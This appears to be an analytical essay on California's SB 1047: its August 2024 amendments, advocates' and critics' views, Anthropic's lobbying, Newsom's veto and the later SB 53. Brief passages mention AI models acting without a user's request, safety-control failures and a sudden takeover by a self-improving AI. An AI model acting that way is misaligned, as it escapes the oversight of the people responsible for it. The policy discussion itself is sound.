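Tegmark's comparison was about Anthropic's July proposal and does not fit the final bill well. Developers still had to test their models before release, and courts could still intervene before harm, as the Future of Life Institute itself explained after the amendments. The comparison also overstated how strict the July text was, since that text never required developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. But Tegmark's concern about the regulator still applies, because the amendments removed the officials who would have read developers' submissions.

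Once developers had published their protocols, academics, journalists and rival companies could have done some of that reading and looked for weaknesses. But companies might have published reassuring documents with little substance. Zvi joked that Meta could satisfy the bill's bare definition of a protocol with a document written to mock the idea of safety, as long as it also required Meta to obey it.

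Such a document would have failed the act's other requirements, as Zvi pointed out. A protocol had to describe in detail, among other things:

- how the developer's tests dealt with the risk that someone would modify the model after training;
- how the developer would carry out its safeguards;
- when it would shut the model down;
- how it could change the protocol itself.

A vague protocol would therefore have been a violation in its own right. Outsiders might still have struggled to prove it, because developers could redact trade secrets and say that the missing details were in the redacted passages. The Attorney General could demand the full version, but would have needed technical help to judge it.

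Auditors came closest to replacing the Division. They would have seen the unredacted documents, and they would have had to report any violations and assess the company's internal controls. Amodei complained in his letter that auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including its reasonable-care language, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic feared that this could bring back some unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, although its best understanding was that it would not.

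The published audit reports were one of the more encouraging features of the amended bill for anyone worried about weak enforcement. A report that found violations would have been awkward for the Attorney General to ignore, and it would have supplied much of the evidence for a lawsuit. The weakness was that each developer would have chosen, and presumably paid, its own auditor. The letter also noted that companies would not have had to adopt their auditors' recommendations.

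Incident reports would have given the state some information directly. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General about events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request. Some of these events might also have helped establish the imminent threat required for a fine. But the rule depended on the developer noticing the incident and admitting that it was serious.

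Whistleblowers could have revealed some of the same information without the company's cooperation. Employees could have taken their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, either of whom could have made a complaint public. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who complained monthly updates, and show complaints to officers and directors at least quarterly, which would have made it hard for directors to claim that nobody had told them. But a technical warning sent to the state could still have reached a lawyer with no means of judging it.

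The amended bill's ban on misleading statements about safety protocols was narrower than it might seem. In his letter, Amodei listed honesty with the public about these protocols as one of the bill's main benefits, and observed that nothing at the time stopped companies from making misleading statements about them. The final text prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they also violated some other provision of state law.

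Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic. He predicted that in the "real world" expensive lawyers would scare most companies into complying, and Lovely agreed that the change to penalties sounded more damaging than it was. This is plausible for the clear duties. A company's lawyers would have been reluctant to let a senior officer sign a compliance statement if it had no auditor or published protocol, and they would have worried about how an ignored warning might look to a jury after a disaster. They would have had less to say about whether a protocol that met the formal requirements was good enough.

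Cohen also made his prediction only about *most* companies. In the same discussion of the amendments, he hoped Anthropic would remember that being safe itself "solves absolutely nothing" unless other developers are safe too. By that reasoning, a single frontier developer that ignored its lawyers could have caused the disaster the bill was supposed to prevent.

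## Was the weaker bill worth backing, and what did the concessions achieve?

Safety advocates who regretted the August amendments still had to decide whether to support the weakened bill. Writing in *AI #78* a week after the committee vote, Zvi thought the amended bill was more likely to pass than the earlier version and had a better ratio of benefits to costs, but would do less good overall.

Whether the amendments were a good trade depended on how much of the bill's benefit they removed and how much they raised its chance of becoming law. Suppose the July bill had a 30 percent chance. If the amendments removed 40 percent of its benefit, they had to raise that chance to 50 percent to keep the expected benefit the same. If they removed only 10 percent, a rise to about 33 percent would have been enough.

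Advocates disagreed about how much the amendments had weakened the bill. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*, said the bill was still an improvement, especially for its whistleblower protections, but that the latest changes hurt its core aim of overseeing extremely powerful systems. David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, thought the bill was now "unlikely to materially reduce risk from dangerous models". Zvi still called it "highly useful". Neither Piper nor Manheim urged lawmakers in these comments to reject the bill, but if Manheim was right, making it more likely to pass achieved very little.

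### The case for signing it anyway

Marcus said the amendments broke his heart, but he still wanted Newsom to sign the bill. He expected it to work mainly as a deterrent. Even if the state never penalised anyone under it, companies that knew they could be liable might think harder about what they released. He hoped this would prevent another Ford Pinto, the 1970s car whose fuel tank was prone to catching fire in rear-end collisions.

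He also argued on political grounds that if the bill failed, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins", and later state and federal efforts would suffer. If it passed and AI companies stayed in California and kept innovating, the warnings from Andreessen Horowitz would lose their credibility. Yoshua Bengio made the same point to him by email. A weak law could have served this purpose almost as well as a strong one, since the purpose was only to show that AI companies could survive regulation.

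Marcus also worried that a weak law could backfire, because legislators might pass it and decide they had taken care of AI. The bill did little about deepfakes, discrimination or disinformation, and he wanted it to be the first of many laws, including federal ones.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *In Support of SB 1047* after the Assembly vote. He had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He thought the bill did "remarkably little" for one that had caused such a fight, but he backed it because it was the step available. He agreed in principle with opponents that Congress should regulate AI instead, but he saw almost no chance of Congress acting soon.

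Aaronson wrote that the bill would matter most if the dangers of AI grew gradually and governments had time to respond step by step, as they had with earlier technologies. He added that people who expected a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI might find it basically irrelevant, like "tissue paper" in front of a tank.

This helps to explain why advocates could agree that the bill was weaker and still disagree about how much protection had been lost. If AI causes small disasters before large ones, companies can still learn in time from fines that depend on harm. If a takeover comes without warning, the July fines would probably not have stopped it either. The August concessions removed the most protection in the cases between these two, where the first serious accident is already a catastrophe but an alert regulator could have prevented it.

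A commenter on Aaronson's blog, writing as Neil, argued that the law could make matters worse. Courts would compare each developer's precautions with those of its peers, so every company would copy the same plan, and a flaw in that plan would make them all fail in the same way. The worry is reasonable, but copying would not have been a complete defence under the bill, and companies already had commercial reasons to imitate each other's safety policies.

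### Whom did the concessions win over?

The amendments improved several doubters' opinions of the bill. The economist Samuel Hammond, who had earlier said it went too far, now called it "a very reasonable bill". Charles Foster, a commentator, said he no longer thought it was a bad bill. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, praised the changes without fully endorsing the bill.

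Buterin had worried that a fixed computing threshold would gradually cover everyone, and that the shutdown rules could amount to a ban on open-source AI. He said earlier revisions had resolved both problems, and that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the clearer liability rules helped further. Wiener could have made all these changes without giving up the Frontier Model Division or fines before any harm occurred. Safety advocates lost fairly little from the concessions that pleased Buterin, and the ones they regretted were mostly those Anthropic had asked for.

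The amendments won a favourable but hesitant judgment from Anthropic. In his letter to Newsom of 21 August, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He said the amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's fears about innovation and that the cost of complying looked manageable. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who in his view had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

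Other opponents hardly changed their positions. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as window dressing. Dean Ball, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, acknowledged improvements but still thought the liability rules would leave open models in "a kind of purgatory". Representative Zoe Lofgren called the new version "considerably better" but still wanted the Legislature to reject it. She saw little evidence for the bill's premise, considered its thresholds arbitrary, feared it would harm open-source developers, and thought nuclear and biological risks were a matter for the federal government.

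Wiener could not have met most of Lofgren's objections by softening the bill further, because they applied to any state law about catastrophic AI risk. Softening it would not have satisfied *The Economist* either. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* reports that the magazine's editorial against the bill described belief in such catastrophes as "quasi-religious".

Aaronson suggested another reason why concessions might fail. The tech industry's opposition made sense to him only as a fear of precedent: once lawmakers accepted that people worried about AI catastrophes deserved a hearing, those people would come back for more. Someone with that fear has little reason to care how mild the first law is. Marcus wanted the weak bill for nearly the same reason, because later laws could build on it.

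### What does the veto show?

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on where and how people used a model.

Some of this was a serious policy disagreement. Brookings had listed whether to regulate model development or applications among the genuine disputes about the bill. But the remark about small models is hard to reconcile with the rest of the debate. Many opponents had complained that the bill might apply to small companies, and Wiener had narrowed it in response. A bill that also covered cheap models would have made those opponents angrier.

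The August amendments changed how the state would supervise and punish developers of the largest models, but kept the bill's focus on those models, which was Newsom's stated objection. If his veto message gave his real reasons, the concessions addressed the wrong problem. Otherwise, nobody outside his office can say how much they mattered to him. Aaronson noted at the time that both sides were lobbying Newsom hard.

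Still, the veto alone does not prove that the concessions were useless. The amendments may have raised the chance of a signature from, say, 20 percent to 40 percent, or they may have had no effect, and we can't tell which from a single veto. Wiener had to decide in August, when the state faced a deficit, the bill still had to clear the suspense file, and the governor was undecided. The amended bill did pass the Legislature.

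Wiener's concessions probably did not lose California a tougher law, because a governor who vetoed the weaker bill would almost certainly have vetoed the stronger one. The concessions could do lasting damage only if legislators writing later bills treated the August text as the most they could ask for.

### Did Anthropic gut the bill or make it viable?

In late 2025 a critic of Anthropic claimed that the company had lobbied hard to water down SB 1047, had tried to kill it, and behaved better than other AI companies only because its staff pushed back. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who said he was giving his own views, rated the three claims "complicated, false, and false". He wrote that the first was complicated because Anthropic had tried to move from a strong bill that was not viable to a weaker, viable one.

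That reply largely concedes that the bill was weakened and defends the changes as necessary to pass anything. This defense depends on the strong version having been unable to pass, but Hatfield-Dodds offered no public evidence of that. The Senate had approved a broader version almost unanimously in May, although opponents had not yet mounted their full campaign. The veto supports his view of the strong bill, because Newsom was very unlikely to have signed it, but it also shows that even the weaker bill could not become law under this governor.

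A sceptical reader of the exchange asked whether public support from one of the leading AI companies might have made the stronger bill viable. The question is fair because Anthropic's own position affected the bill's chances, which it was also predicting in July 2024.

To support the charge that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, the critic pointed out that some of the company's proposals fell within the remit of other legislative committees, each of which might have demanded its own chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had called this "a cynical procedural move". The proposals did put the bill at risk, but that does not show that Anthropic wanted it to fail. Much of the remaining evidence came from unnamed sources, and Hatfield-Dodds said he had non-public information that suggested the opposite, so outsiders cannot settle that part of the argument.

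The better-documented complaint is about what Anthropic did after the amendments. By Zvi's count, the company got three of its six major requests outright and two more for the most part. That count is a little generous, since he treated the whistleblower protections as narrowed when they still covered contractors. Amodei described the result as "halfway" between Anthropic's proposal and the original bill. Zvi called on the company to support the bill publicly and said that silence would make it less trustworthy on policy.

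Anthropic's August letter came close to supporting the bill but did not declare support. Its July letter had stated a formal position, "support if amended", while the August subject line read only "SB 1047 (Wiener)". The critic argued that Sacramento offices sort letters by their stated position and would not have counted this one as support. Newsom's staff may have read it more carefully, since it was addressed to him and came from a prominent company. But Wiener had made large concessions without a promise of support, and he received a tentative judgment in the bill's favour and a list of complaints.

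### What California passed a year later

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts to advise the state on AI. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. An early California State Assembly analysis had left the size of the penalty open. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

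| | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Fines before harm | Only with an imminent threat | Yes, including for breaking the developer's own framework |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
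| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |

SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it reversed one of the concessions safety advocates regretted most. In the earlier example of a $200 million model and a skipped test, the July 2024 text allowed a fine of up to $20 million before any harm or imminent threat. The August text allowed no fine at that stage, and SB 53 allows up to $1 million. That is trivial for such a company, though a public finding that it broke its own safety promises could hurt more. SB 53 also directly prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whereas the amended SB 1047 prohibited them only if they broke another state law.

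Anthropic benefited from the change. In 2024 it had asked for a 15-day reporting period and the exclusion of contractors, and Wiener had refused both. SB 53 also resembles the first two parts of the framework that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, in which developers publish protocols and the state enforces honesty. It omits the third part, liability for inadequate protocols after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of the framework.

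Amodei wrote in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 has the same problem, because its fines make a developer keep its promises but give it no reason to make ambitious ones. Ordinary negligence law still applies after a disaster, but SB 53 doesn't add the clarity that Amodei had counted among the main benefits of SB 1047.

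The new law, SB 53, focuses on developers of very large models, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it even though his complaint about smaller models applied to it as well. This suggests that the burden on large developers had mattered more in 2024 than his veto message implied, and that Wiener was right to think a lighter bill had better prospects. But the lighter text may not be the only reason Newsom signed, because a year had passed, the expert group had reported, and Anthropic was now openly in favour.

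Some predictions from 2024 fared badly. John Pressman, a commentator who had come to accept SB 1047, thought the realistic alternative was a law written just after something frightening happened. California instead passed a milder law without waiting for a disaster. Marcus feared that defeat would discourage further attempts, but the sponsors were back within months. He also expected later efforts to suffer, which was arguably closer to the truth, since the law that passed has no audits and no duty of care.

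### Amodei's change of position

In his August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that detailed rules could make more sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had settled on best practices. He cited aviation and car manufacturing as industries where such rules often work well. In the meantime, he preferred flexible arrangements, such as outside auditors or laws that required a safety process without dictating its contents.

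He kept roughly to that timetable. In June 2026 he told ABC News that Anthropic was proposing to let the government "block deployment of unsafe technology" in a narrow way (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). In November 2026, two years and three months after the letter, he went further and called for government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). No version of SB 1047 had required a developer to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model.

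Amodei's reasons had changed more than the dates. In 2024 he tied stricter rules to the maturity of the field. In the November essay he emphasized the danger more, along with whether developers would be "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looked wrong. He also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Tegmark had made much the same argument against Anthropic's proposals in 2024.

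Amodei can consistently hold that government needed less power over weaker models and needs more over stronger ones. But his later position strengthens one argument for having created the Frontier Model Division, because an office created only once lawmakers need it would not have two years of experience. It does not prove that the division would have made good decisions in 2025. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, an office that had spent its first years reading safety protocols and learning which ones were good would have been useful by the time he wanted the state to judge whether a training run was safe.
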